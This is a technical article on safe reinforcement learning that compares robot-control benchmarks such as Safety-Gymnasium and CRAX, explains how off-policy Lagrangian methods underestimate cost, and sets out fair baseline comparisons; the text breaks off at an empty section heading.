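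Safety-Gymnasium, also from 2023, rebuilds Safety Gym to run on current versions of MuJoCo. Ji and colleagues added the velocity tasks, two more robots, multi-agent tasks and tasks with camera input. Tomilin and colleagues call it the most widely used benchmark for safe continuous control.

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) uses nine tasks from industrial planning instead of robotics, including running power stations, blending fuels and managing stock. In the power station task, the agent switches generators on and off and sets their output, so it makes both yes-or-no and continuous decisions. In the two chemical scheduling tasks, if the agent orders a batch that the plant can't produce, the simulator reduces it to a feasible size and adds a cost for the difference. Part of the cost therefore measures how much correction the agent needed rather than harm that occurred.

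CRAX, from June 2026, returns to robots and runs both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor. It has eight tasks, each with three difficulty levels. Tomilin and colleagues tested them with these robots and settings:

| Task | Robot | What incurs cost | Level 1 | Level 3 | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Point | Hazard zones, solid obstacles | 12 hazards | 20 hazards | 1,000 |
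| Circle | Point | Leaving the boundary, hazards | Wide area, no hazards | Narrow area, 2 hazards | 1,000 |
| Push | Point | Hazard zones, solid obstacles | Goal stays still | Goal moves | 2,000 |
| Velocity | Humanoid | Speed above the limit | 1.41 m/s | 0.71 m/s | 2,000 |
| Height | Humanoid | Body above the ceiling | 1.30 m | 1.00 m | 1,000 |
| Pathway | Two-legged walker | Feet in hazard zones, falling | Gaps up to 6 m | Gaps up to 2 m | 2,000 |
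| Lift | Six-legged spider | Restricted feet on the ground | 2 feet restricted | 4 feet restricted | 500 |
| Reach | Two-link arm | Any part of the arm over a hazard | 4 hazards | 10 hazards | 200 |

These tasks use five types of constraint: hazards, speed, height, contact and boundaries. Contact and height constraints are useful additions because they restrict how a robot moves, not just where or how fast. For example, a spider that must keep two feet in the air needs a new gait, whereas a HalfCheetah under a speed limit can use a slower version of its old one.

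Speed is CRAX's main advantage. On the same hardware, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at between 3,000 and 20,000 simulated steps per second, depending on the task, and ran out of memory beyond 256 parallel copies of the environment. CRAX reached about 340,000 on Humanoid Velocity and around a million on Point Goal and Ant Velocity, which is 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's peak. With only a few parallel copies, Safety-Gymnasium was faster. Simulating 500 million steps takes about seven hours at 20,000 steps per second and just over eight minutes at a million. Tomilin and colleagues ran all their experiments on one processor in two weeks and estimate that Safety-Gymnasium would have taken almost a year. Researchers can use the time saved for more seeds, more limits and longer training.

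### Checking that the limit binds

A cost limit *binds* if it rules out the policy that would otherwise be best. Let R*(d) be the highest average return of any policy whose average cost is at most d, and let R*(∞) be the highest return with no limit at all. The limit binds when

$$R^*(d) < R^*(\infty)$$

If the best unconstrained policy has a constraint cost at or below the limit d, it also solves the constrained problem, so a method that ignores cost can find that solution.

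One way to check a task is to train an unconstrained method and see whether its cost exceeds the limit. At Level 1, unconstrained PPO stayed within the limit on only two CRAX tasks: Humanoid Height, with a return of 5,230 and a cost of 20.2, and Walker Pathway, with a return of 8,262 and a cost of 15.0. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that methods differ only in reward on these tasks, so a lower cost should not count in a method's favor. On Walker Pathway, for example, FOCOPS had a cost of 6.2, but its return was only 877, nearly 90% lower than PPO's, and PPO was already within the limit. PPO exceeded the limit on Walker Pathway only at Level 3, where its cost was 36.7.

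The check's weakness is that it tests a trained policy, while the definition concerns the best possible one. An unconstrained method can stay within the limit because it hasn't learned the task well enough to break it, which would explain why SAC exceeded the limit on Humanoid Height and PPO didn't. On Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limited humanoid, PPO reached a cost of 960 in the experiments of Ji and colleagues, with a return of 9,118, 1.5 times SAC's. The cost of 41 that OmniSafe reports for SAC would, on its own, suggest that the constraint is mild.

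An unconstrained run can end far from the optimum. On CRAX's Point Goal at Level 2, unconstrained PPO reached a return of 30.0 with a cost of 97, while FOCOPS reached 73.3 with a cost of 24.6. A cost limit cannot raise the best achievable return, so PPO must have missed a much better policy. Besides matching the algorithm family, anyone running the check should therefore train the unconstrained method until its return stops rising, and publish that return next to the cost.

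The unconstrained cost also shows how hard a limit is to meet. In the results of Ji and colleagues, meeting a limit of 25 requires cutting PPO's cost by 97% on the humanoid velocity task, but by only 48% on the easier Point Goal task, where PPO's cost was 48. An average over both tasks treats the limit as equally hard to meet on each.

A constraint can also be so strict that a task is no longer useful for comparing safe methods. At Level 3 of Spider Lift, the six-legged robot may put only its two middle feet on the ground. Unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 15.6 with a constraint cost of 136. Five constrained methods met the cost limit, but none earned a reward above 0.1. Perhaps no policy can walk this way, or perhaps nobody has trained one yet. Either way, we can't currently use this task to distinguish a good safe method from one that leaves the robot standing still.

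### Why one limit is not enough

A result at d = 25 is one point on the curve R*(d), and the curve's shape matters to anyone with a different tolerance for harm. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lag with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and its costs followed the limit on every task. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the return much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this asymmetry. Take the best policy for a limit of 15 and the best for a limit of 35, and toss a coin before each episode to decide which to use. The average cost of this mixture is at most 25, and its return is the average of the two returns. The best policy for a limit of 25 must do at least as well:

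$$R^*(25)\ge \tfrac12 R^*(15)+\tfrac12 R^*(35)$$

Rearranging gives

$$R^*(25)-R^*(15)\ge R^*(35)-R^*(25)$$

so tightening the limit by 10 always costs at least as much return as loosening it by 10 gains. This holds for the best possible policies. Trained ones can deviate from it, and a method whose return drops when the limit is loosened has a training problem.

The choice of cost limit can decide which method ranks first. On Humanoid Velocity at Level 1, CRPO, which alternates between raising reward and lowering cost, earned a reward of 2,824 with a cost of 29.0. PPO-Lag earned 2,443 with a cost of 12.0. With a limit of 25, only PPO-Lag counts as safe. With a limit of 30, both do, and CRPO ranks first because its reward is higher. Nothing about the humanoid makes 25 more reasonable than 30, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice.

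The CRAX experiment covers one method, and its limits differ from the default of 25 by only 40%. It doesn't show whether methods would rank the same at 15 or 35 as they do at 25. Testing that requires retraining every method at every limit, because a method learns a different policy for a limit of 15 than for 25. Limits set at fractions of the unconstrained cost, such as 50%, 10% and 2%, would cover more of the curve and be roughly comparable across tasks.

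### Different costs under the same name

Papers often describe their tasks as "MuJoCo with safety constraints", but this doesn't specify the cost. Even a cost based on speed can be defined in several ways. Safety-Gymnasium counts the steps above a speed limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the cost in its running tasks as the speed itself, so every movement adds to it. A designer could also define the cost as control effort, the sum of the squared motor commands, which the standard HalfCheetah task subtracts from the reward.

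Suppose that one HalfCheetah runs at a steady 3.0 metres per second with all six motor commands at 60% of their maximum, and another runs more smoothly at 3.5 metres per second with commands at 50%. Over 1,000 steps, their costs would be:

| Definition of cost | 3.0 m/s, commands at 60% | 3.5 m/s, commands at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, added up over steps | 3,000 | 3,500 |
| Steps above 3.21 m/s | 0 | 1,000 |
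| Squared motor commands, added up | 2,160 | 1,500 |

The slower robot is perfectly safe by the step count, only slightly better by total speed, and worse by effort. A limit of 25 widens these differences. At a twentieth of a second per step, a total speed of 25 lets the robot travel only 1.25 metres in the entire episode. This almost prohibits movement, and because the reward is also speed, it directly caps the return.

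A paper's definition of cost may not match its software. In their main text, Ji and colleagues describe the velocity cost as the robot's speed, but their appendix and Safety-Gymnasium's documentation define it as the number of steps in which the robot exceeds a speed limit. The 2025 paper names Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks as its source, so it may have repeated the main text's description while running the code that counts steps. Reported results can often show which definition was used. PPO's HalfCheetah earned a return of 7,014 in 1,000 steps, which implies an average speed of at least 7 metres per second. If cost were speed, it would total about 7,000. Ji and colleagues report 933, so their software counts steps.

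Navigation costs have changed in a similar way. Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to any unsafe step, even if the robot touches two objects at once. Ji and colleagues argue that this loses information, because knocking a vase away at high speed should incur a higher cost than nudging it. In Safety-Gymnasium, they let costs vary in size and add up across objects. They also altered the Point and Car robots to reduce shaking. Point Goal scores from the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

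CRAX's Point Goal also differs, with more goals and denser hazards inside a walled arena, and Tomilin and colleagues warn against comparing its scores with Safety-Gymnasium's. They did match one task across the two benchmarks, in which a four-legged robot has a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second, and trained PPO-Lag on both versions for two million steps. Both runs reached a return of about 3,000 with costs around 25, after about one million steps in CRAX and about 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. The simulators handle contact differently and the PPO implementations differ, so the number of steps a method needs isn't comparable across benchmarks, even on a matched task.

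### What the tasks leave out

Many hazards in these benchmarks have no physical effect. A robot that enters one of Safety Gym's circles doesn't slow down, break or stop, and keeps collecting reward. Zhao and colleagues also criticise Safety Gym's simple treatment of contact, in which objects don't bounce apart realistically. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their suite doesn't fully cover constraints that arise when people work alongside machines. Ramanujam and colleagues find the robot benchmarks too unlike industrial problems, where one decision can affect equipment, stock and deadlines many steps later.

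Safety Gym also gives its robots unusually convenient information. Each lidar sensor detects only one kind of object, so the agent gets separate readings for hazards and goals. Unlike a real robot with a camera, it never has to work out which objects are dangerous.

Tomilin and colleagues tested how much the type of observation matters by replacing the usual sensor readings with colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. They trained unconstrained PPO and three constrained methods, using either a camera on the robot or one that viewed it from outside. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from images. Because unconstrained PPO also failed, the obstacle on those tasks is learning to see and move, even without a safety constraint.

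The other three tasks, Point Goal, Point Push and Point Circle, do provide information about safety. Every method earned less reward with the robot's own camera than with sensor readings, and even less with the outside camera. No method learned to push the block using the outside camera. The constrained methods also had more trouble staying within the cost limit when they used images, especially from the outside camera. Tomilin and colleagues consider safe learning from pixels largely unsolved.

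## How off-policy baselines learn, and why they misjudge cost

SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag update a policy using a neural network's prediction of the policy's future cost. When that prediction is too low, training can settle on a policy that exceeds the cost limit.

### One update of SAC and TD3

After each action, the program stores the step in the replay buffer, draws a random batch of old steps, and updates the critics and then the actor.

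To train a critic on a stored step, the program computes a target by adding the step's reward to the critic's discounted prediction for the next state. If HalfCheetah earned a reward of 3 and the critic predicts 290 for the next state, the target is 3 + 0.99 × 290 = 290.1, and the update moves the prediction for the earlier state towards it. Learning one prediction from another is called *bootstrapping*. Over many updates, it carries information about later rewards back to earlier states.

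The documentation of d3rlpy, an open-source reinforcement learning library, gives SAC's target as

$$y = r+\gamma\Big(\min_{j=1,2}Q_j(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\Big)$$

Here s′ is the stored next state and a′ is an action that the current policy would take there. This lets SAC learn from old data, since the stored step only has to record what followed from action a in state s, which doesn't depend on the policy that chose a.

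SAC trains two reward critics from different random starting weights and uses the lower of their predictions. The last term is a bonus for randomness, with weight α, which keeps the policy trying different actions. Each critic's update reduces the squared gap between its prediction and y. The actor's update then reduces

$$\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)-\min_{j=1,2}Q_j(s,a)$$

Because the critics are networks, the program can calculate how their predictions would change if each motor pushed slightly harder, and adjust the actor accordingly.

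The targets come from slowly updated copies of the critics. In Li and colleagues' experiments, each update moved the copies 0.5% of the way towards the current critics. Without the copies, every update to the critics would also shift their targets.

TD3 introduced the twin critics that SAC now uses. Its actor outputs a single action for each state, so TD3 has no randomness bonus and instead adds noise to the actions while collecting data. TD3 also adds a little noise to a′ in the target, which makes it harder for the actor to exploit a narrow error in the critic, and it updates the actor once for every two critic updates.

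### Adding a cost critic and a multiplier

SAC-Lag adds a critic for cost, whose target is c + γQ_c(s′, a′), and includes its prediction in the actor's loss. Liu and colleagues write the result as

$$J_\pi=\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)-\min_{j=1,2}Q_{r,j}(s,a)+\lambda\,Q_c(s,a)\Big]$$

TD3-Lag drops the first term and uses one reward critic instead of the minimum of two. The multiplier λ sets how much predicted reward is needed to offset each unit of predicted cost. At λ = 2, an extra unit of cost improves the objective only if it brings more than two extra units of reward. Many programs also divide the loss by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't cause huge updates. The example code in Safe Policy Optimization's *Lagrangian Methods* does this for on-policy methods.

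The multiplier has its own update:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)\big)$$

where η is a learning rate and Ĵ_c is an estimate of the policy's current cost. Implementations differ in where that estimate comes from. The equations of Liu and colleagues and of Li and colleagues use the cost critic's average prediction. OmniSafe's SAC-Lag uses the average cost of recent episodes, although its actor still learns from the critic.

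Whether the multiplier is based on the critic or on measured episodes determines which critic errors do harm. Suppose the critic's cost predictions are 5 too low for every action. The actor's update is unaffected, because the differences between actions are still correct. But a multiplier based on the critic would stop rising while the true cost was still 5 above the limit, whereas one based on measured episodes would keep rising until the cost came down. If the errors differ between actions, the actor learns the wrong preferences with either multiplier.

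Researchers can run different versions of a baseline under the same name. In FSRL, another open-source library, the agent called SACLag updates the multiplier differently, using PID control.

### Why cost swings around the limit

A small model shows how the multiplier overshoots. Suppose the cost limit is 25, η is 0.05, and reward and cost balance at λ = 1, so the policy's cost stays constant there. Each unit of λ above 1 lowers cost by 20 per round, and each unit below 1 raises it by 20. Training starts with a cost of 45 and λ = 1.

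| Round | Cost before | New λ | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 2 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 45 |
| 6 | 45 | 1 | 45 |

In the first round, λ becomes 1 + 0.05 × (45 − 25) = 2 and cost falls to 25. The policy is now at its cost limit, but λ is still twice its balanced value, so cost keeps falling, to 5. By the time cost has climbed back to 25, λ is 0 and nothing stops cost from rising further. After round 6 the cycle starts again.

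The cost averages exactly 25 over the cycle, but the final policy has a cost of 5 if training stops after round 3 and 45 if it stops after round 6. In this model, a smaller η makes the cycle longer without making the swings much smaller.

Liu and colleagues suggest a second possible cause of such oscillation in real training. If the policy has spent most of its time outside the safe region, the reward critic has been trained on little data from inside it, so its predictions there can be unreliable when the policy enters the region.

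### PID control and CVPO

The ordinary multiplier adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel added the other two terms of a standard PID controller:

$$\lambda_k=\max\Big(0,\;K_I\sum_{i\le k}e_i+K_P\,e_k+K_D\max(0,\hat J_{c,k}-\hat J_{c,k-1})\Big),\qquad e_k=\hat J_{c,k}-d$$

The proportional term, with gain K_P, responds to the current violation and falls to zero as soon as cost returns to the limit. The derivative term, with gain K_D, raises λ while cost is increasing, even if cost is still below the limit.

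Adding only a proportional term with K_P = 0.05 removes the cycle from the model above. In the first round, the accumulated part of λ is 2 and the proportional part is 1, so λ = 3 and cost falls from 45 to 5. In the second round, the two parts are 1 and −1, so λ = 0 and cost returns to 25. In the third round, λ = 1 and cost stays at 25.

This gain works perfectly because the model's response to λ is known exactly. A robot's response is unknown and changes as the policy learns, which may be why the reported benefits are uneven. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, compared both kinds of multiplier on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. SAC-PID's mean cost exceeded the limit on three tasks and SAC-Lag's on four, but TD3-PID's exceeded it on five and TD3-Lag's on only two. A few of these costs were less than one unit over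 the limit, though TD3-PID's reached 56 on Car Goal.

CVPO (constrained variational policy optimization) avoids the slowly changing multiplier by splitting the actor's update into two steps. First, it samples several candidate actions in each state and finds the weights on them that give the highest predicted reward while keeping predicted cost within the limit and staying close to the current policy. Then it trains the actor to imitate the weighted actions. The first step is a convex optimization problem, so a solver can find the right λ for the current critics directly instead of adjusting it gradually.

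The result still depends on the cost critic. Suppose two candidates have predicted costs of 40 and 10. Weighting them equally gives an average of 25, which exactly meets a limit of 25. If the first candidate's true cost is 60, the same weights give an average of 35.

### Why predicted costs come out too low

Random errors in the cost critic don't cancel out, because the actor's training favours actions with low predicted cost. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 7 or 13 with equal probability. The lower estimate is 13 only when both are, which happens a quarter of the time, and is otherwise 7. If the actor chooses the action with the lower estimate, the predicted cost of its choice averages 8.5, which is 1.5 too low, even though the estimate for each action is correct on average. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate averages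 about 7.01, and a robot with continuous motor commands has far more than ten actions to choose from.

Bootstrapping spreads the error because each target includes the prediction for the action the policy would take next. If each step makes the target another 0.1 too low and the discount factor is 0.99, the errors add up to 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 10.

The same effect makes predicted rewards too high, which is why SAC and TD3 use the lower of two reward critics' estimates. For cost, the cautious choice is the higher of two estimates. In the example above, suppose two critics estimate the cost of each action independently and the method keeps the higher estimate for each action. The lower of the two kept estimates then averages 10.4, close to the true cost of 10.

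Standard SAC-Lag lacks this protection. Liu and colleagues describe it as having two reward critics but only one cost critic, so it corrects for optimistic estimates of reward but not of cost. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that methods of this type are highly susceptible to errors in estimated cost because they alternate between updating the policy and the multiplier.

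Li and colleagues measured the error by comparing critics' predictions with the costs of recorded test episodes on five navigation tasks. Early in training, the critics underestimated cost, and the policies exceeded the limit. Costs are rare in these tasks. At the cost limit of 10 per 400-step episode, a batch of 256 steps would contain only about six costly ones. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are this sparse, underestimation is a bigger problem than the way the agent explores.

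### A limit on the wrong scale

Even a perfect cost critic can enforce the wrong limit. The usual limit of 25 refers to undiscounted cost over an episode, whereas the critic predicts discounted cost. If a policy has a steady cost of x per step, the discounted total is

$$x\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots)=\frac{x}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 100x for γ = 0.99. A method that holds this value at 25 therefore allows x = 0.25. Over 1,000 steps, that is 250 violations, ten times the intended number.

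Li and colleagues avoid the problem by converting the limit for every off-policy method they test, using a formula they credit to the CVPO paper:

$$d_Q=d_{\text{episode}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{T(1-\gamma)}$$

The formula divides the limit evenly among the T steps of an episode and adds up the discounted shares. For a limit of 25, 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, it gives a discounted limit of 2.5. An accumulated error of 10 in the critic, as in the bootstrapping example, would be four times this discounted limit.

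The formula assumes that violations are spread evenly. If all 25 come at the very start, their discounted cost is about 22, almost nine times the converted limit.

OmniSafe's SAC-Lag updates its multiplier by comparing the cost limit with the undiscounted cost of whole episodes, so the limit needs no conversion. The settings listed on OmniSafe's documentation page *Lagrange Multiplier* therefore include a cost limit but no discount factor or episode length. Setting that limit to the converted value of 2.5 would make the constraint ten times too strict.

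In their equations, Liu and colleagues compare the critic's discounted prediction with 25 without any conversion. Taken literally, the equations would permit 250 violations. But their own method's average costs are all below 16, and they built it on OmniSafe's code, so the software may well use episode costs for the main multiplier. A reader judging a paper's baseline has to find out which quantity the code compares with the limit.

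### Pessimism and its price

Most remedies for underestimation make the cost estimate deliberately pessimistic. Worst-case SAC (WCSAC) trains its cost critic to predict the whole distribution of future cost, and its actor minimises the average of the worst outcomes (CVaR) instead of the overall average. In Keswani and colleagues' experiments, WCSAC kept its mean cost within the limit on nine of ten tasks. It also had the lowest return of the six methods on five of the tasks, including all four with the Point or Car robot.

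CAL, the method of Wu and colleagues, trains several cost critics and raises the estimate when they disagree. It also adds a squared penalty to the objective, which becomes

$$Q_r-\lambda(Q_c-d)-\frac{\kappa}{2}(Q_c-d)^2$$

Differentiating with respect to Q_c shows that the effective weight on cost is λ + κ(Q_c − d). The penalty therefore works like the proportional term in a PID controller, but it uses the critic's predicted cost instead of measured cost. Li and colleagues use κ = 10, so with λ = 1 and a converted limit of 2.5, the weight is 2 when predicted cost is 2.6 and 0 when it is 2.4. If the formula gives a negative weight, the method maximises reward alone.

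ORAC combines WCSAC's critic with CAL's penalty. While collecting data, it also favours actions that might have high reward and low cost, given the uncertainty in its critics. This can correct excessive pessimism, because the agent tries these actions and learns their true cost, but nothing keeps the cost incurred during data collection within the limit.

Too much pessimism can stop a robot from doing its task. Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026), largely the same team as Li and colleagues, tested this effect in *COP-Q*. On four speed-limited robots, SAC-Lag with a single cost critic broke the limit on three. CAL and a version of SAC-Lag with pessimistic cost critics were safer but learned more slowly. On difficult navigation tasks, both had almost no cost but a much lower return than the paper's new method, COP-Q.

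COP-Q reduces pessimism about reward without reducing it for safety. Three critics each predict both reward and safety, and the program measures how their errors vary together. If critics that overestimate safety tend to underestimate reward, both predictions are unlikely to be too high at once, so subtracting a full margin for error from each is excessive.

The calculation is easiest to follow in their tasks without a cost limit, where falling ends the episode and higher is better for both signals. Let σ_c and σ_r be the standard deviations of the critics' safety and reward predictions, and ρ their correlation. With the published settings, COP-Q subtracts

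$$\frac{\sigma_c}{\sqrt2}\ \text{from safety}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma_r\big(\rho+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\big)}{\sqrt2}\ \text{from reward}$$

The reward margin depends on ρ, but the safety margin doesn't. For σ_r = 10, the reward margin is 7.1 if the errors are uncorrelated and 3.6 if ρ = −0.41, the average correlation on the humanoid.

COP-Q also helped most on the humanoid. Its final policies fell in 31 of 1,000 test episodes on average, compared with 912 to 970 for three other ways of combining critics. On the four-legged ant, the policies from all four methods fell between 21 and 31 times. These comparisons used ten seeds, but the alternatives were variants of SAC with no cost limit, so the falls are not evidence about SAC-Lag. Policies that fall in over 90% of episodes have also barely learned to walk, so the humanoid result mainly shows a difference in learning speed.

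In the fall experiments, COP-Q's safety advantage depended on a safety signal that included forward speed as well as a bonus for staying upright. When Li, Zanger and colleagues used only the bonus, which is 1 at every step until the robot falls, COP-Q lost that advantage and training became unstable on the hopper and the humanoid. The critics' safety predictions were too similar to give a reliable correlation. The speed-limit tests used the speed itself as the cost, not Safety-Gymnasium's usual count of steps above the limit, so those results may not carry over to the standard version, although COP-Q did do well on the navigation tasks, where costs are sparse.

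### Limiting cost while exploring

COX-Q, the method of Li and colleagues, addresses both underestimation and the constraint cost incurred while collecting data. Like ORAC, it shifts the actions it tries in a promising direction. If predicted cost is within the limit, that direction is the one that raises predicted reward. If predicted cost is above the limit, COX-Q combines the direction that raises reward with the one that lowers cost. When the combined direction would make reward or cost worse, COX-Q removes the conflicting part.

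It then decides how far to move. Let m be the gap between the limit and the predicted cost, and s the rate at which predicted cost rises along the chosen direction. When both are positive, the step length is

$$\eta^\star=\min(\eta_{\max},\,m/s)$$

If cost is 0.5 below the limit and rises by 0.25 for each unit the action moves, the action can move by at most 2 units. If cost is already above the limit and would rise further, the action doesn't move. The program also shortens the maximum step when the cost in recently collected data is too high. These limits rely on the critics' predictions, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the limits don't control cost effectively while those predictions are poor, especially early in training.

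On the speed tasks, COX-Q estimates cost with five critics that each predict 25 points of the cost distribution. It pools the points and discards some of the lowest, which counteracts underestimation. On navigation tasks, discarding points slowed learning, so COX-Q keeps them all and uses the average of the worst outcomes, as WCSAC does.

Li and colleagues ran ten seeds on four speed tasks and five navigation tasks. On the speed tasks, COX-Q's test cost quickly fell to almost zero, and its cost during data collection stayed near or below the cost limit. The humanoid task adds little to this result because none of the baseline policies walked fast enough to break the speed limit. The paper gives the cost limit as 5 in the main text but 25 in the appendix.

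On the navigation tasks, COX-Q matched or exceeded the baselines' returns, with the clearest gains on two Car button tasks and a pushing task. The improvement came mainly from better value estimates, and its exploration rule contributed little. Reward and cost directions conflicted in fewer than 10% of the early steps, and a version with the same critics but no special exploration did about as well. These scores aren't comparable with standard Safety-Gymnasium results, because Li and colleagues made each simulated step 2.5 times as long and shortened episodes to 400 steps. They also ran CAL with one update per step instead of its original 20, because 20 updates had made it too cautious with 0-or-1 costs.

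A driving simulator provided a harder test, with a cost limit close to zero. Collisions in 2,000 test episodes were as follows:

| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 194 | 33 | 55 |
| CAL | 186 | 23 | 36 |
| ORAC | 97 | 18 | 28 |
| COX-Q | 99 | 12 | 21 |

ORAC's low number for overtaking is misleading because its car ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 episodes, while COX-Q's never did. The ORAC in this test used the same type of critic as COX-Q, so the difference between them reflects how they explore. COX-Q also had far fewer unsafe events than ORAC while collecting data, for example 1,123 versus 3,589 at the intersection. CAL had even fewer than COX-Q in all three scenarios, including 739 at the intersection.

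Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario, so the table compares individual policies. The gap between 12 and 18 collisions could be due to chance even for those two policies, and training with another seed could reverse the order.

### Measuring cost instead of predicting it

Keswani and colleagues' method, SL-SAC, prevents the critic's errors from affecting the multiplier λ. It records the costs of recent episodes and raises λ when the average of the worst half exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, and half of the recent episodes cost 0 while the other half cost 40. Ordinary SAC-Lag would lower λ because the mean is 20, but SL-SAC would raise it because the worst half averages 40.

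The actor still relies on a cost critic, which predicts the distribution of future cost as in WCSAC. For reward, SL-SAC trains three pairs of critics and adds random noise to their updates, which keeps them from all making the same mistakes. It takes the lower prediction in each pair and averages the three results. When Keswani and colleagues used the lowest of all six predictions instead, a two-legged walker failed to learn, another case of too much pessimism. Adding noise to the cost critic's updates made training less stable.

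On the ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, SL-SAC was within the limit every time and had the lowest mean cost on seven, including a tie with WCSAC at zero on HalfCheetah. It had the highest return among the methods within the limit on four tasks, all with speed limits. On the other six, at least one baseline met the limit and earned more:

| Task | SL-SAC return | SL-SAC cost | Best baseline within the limit | Return | Cost |
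|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Velocity | 3,104 | 3.6 | WCSAC | 2,846 | 10.6 |
| Hopper Velocity | 1,293 | 12.5 | WCSAC | 1,040 | 15.4 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 5,184 | 0.0 | SAC-PID | 5,428 | 0.2 |
| Car Circle | 17.7 | 8.9 | SAC-PID | 28.4 | 11.3 |
| Point Circle | 46.7 | 19.2 | TD3-Lag | 69.6 | 4.0 |
| Point Goal | 11.0 | 16.9 | TD3-PID | 16.4 | 17.4 |

On Point Circle, TD3-Lag did better than SL-SAC on both measures. SL-SAC's lower costs elsewhere are partly due to a stricter constraint. It required the worst half of episodes to average at most 25, while SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag applied that limit to the average over all episodes. Running those baselines with a lower limit would show how much of the difference comes from the rest of SL-SAC's design.

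Measured costs are also limited because they describe only finished episodes, some of them run under slightly older policies. In a driving simulator with a cost limit of 0.1, none of the methods Keswani and colleagues tested brought its average cost down to the limit, although SL-SAC's was the lowest.

### Pulling the actor back towards safety

SGPC, the method of Liu and colleagues, targets the cycle in which λ falls as soon as the policy becomes safe. It adds a second multiplier that doesn't fall.

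During each actor update, the program takes the actor's proposed action a and generates small random changes to it. Together with the option of no change, this gives 16 candidates on speed tasks and 64 on navigation tasks. It selects the change Δa that minimises

$$0.1\,\lVert\Delta a\rVert_1+\max\big(0,\;Q_c(s,a+\Delta a)-\hat g-d\big)$$

The first term penalises large changes, and the second is the predicted violation. The correction ĝ is the gap between the critic's average prediction and the discounted cost measured in recent episodes. Suppose the corrected prediction for the original action is 30 and the limit is 25. Leaving the action alone scores 5. A change of size 0.2 that lowers the prediction to 27 scores 2.02, and a change of size 0.5 that lowers it to 24 scores 0.05. The program selects the change of size 0.5 because it has the lowest score.

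The changed action is only a training reference, and the robot never carries it out. The actor's loss includes the distance to this reference, weighted by the second multiplier, μ, which pulls the policy toward the reference. μ grows whenever the program finds a safer reference. When it finds none, the pull disappears but μ keeps its value. If a later update moves the policy back across the limit, the pull returns at full strength, whereas λ would have to build up again.

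SGPC does not change how the cost critic is trained, so the critic's errors still affect it. The correction ĝ can remove an error that is the same for all actions, but not one that differs between them. Selecting the best of 16 or 64 candidates can make the effect of these errors worse, because it favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

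## Giving every method a fair trial

A new method can beat SAC-Lag because it controls cost better, or because it had more training steps, more tuning or a luckier test. To rule out the last three explanations, a researcher settles five things in this order: the baselines, the training budget, the tuning, the saved network to test and the test episodes.

### Choosing the baselines

OmniSafe's off-policy results show that a method can have a lower cost than SAC or TD3 and still exceed the cost limit. Its developers ran six constrained methods on ten tasks: SAC, TD3 and the older DDPG, each with an ordinary multiplier and with a PID multiplier. All 60 average costs are lower than those of unconstrained SAC and TD3 on the same task, yet 19 are above the limit of 25. On the one-legged Hopper, SAC-PID's cost is 92, far below unconstrained SAC's 975 but nearly four times the limit.

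The unconstrained method still belongs in the comparison, because it helps to show whether the limit binds. It just can't be the only opponent.

A fixed cost penalty is easy to add. It trains the same algorithm on r − wc with a constant weight w. If a paper leaves it out, readers can't tell whether adjusting the weight during training achieved anything. Tomilin and colleagues included PPO with w = 1. On the easiest level of CRAX, it stayed within the limit on seven of the eight tasks, as many as PPO-Lag. On the hardest level, it stayed within the limit on only two, while PPO-Lag did so on all eight. One weight also doesn't suit every task. At Level 1, the fixed penalty led to an average cost of 1.0 on Humanoid Velocity and 151 on Point Push. Testing several weights would make this baseline fairer, since w = 1 is arbitrary.

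The comparison also needs a tuned Lagrangian method from the same family as the new one. If a modified SAC beats PPO-Lag, the gain may come from the replay buffer instead of the safety mechanism, and only a comparison with SAC-Lag can separate the two effects. Both methods should run on the same code. OmniSafe's developers compared their unconstrained SAC with the versions in two other libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. On the ant, its return was 6,012 in Tianshou, 5,456 in OmniSafe and 2,405 in Stable-Baselines3. On Swimmer, the corresponding returns were 44, 46 and 247. A researcher who writes a new method in one library and takes the baseline from another could therefore double a score through the choice of library alone. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by building SGPC into OmniSafe's SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag.

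Finally, the comparison should include a strong recent competitor, because a method can beat SAC-Lag and still be worse than other existing methods. This is often the hardest baseline to run properly. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) listed 13 on-policy methods for the standard constrained problem but only three off-policy ones, all Lagrangian, so a stronger off-policy baseline had to come from elsewhere. Li and colleagues wanted to compare COX-Q with ORAC, whose code wasn't public, so they wrote their own version. On the speed and driving tasks, they found no settings that made the original design stable, so they gave it COX-Q's type of critic. Their results on those tasks are therefore for a hybrid, which may be better or worse than the original ORAC. Reproducing a competitor's published score on one of its original tasks is a good check before using that method as a baseline.

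### Steps, updates or hours

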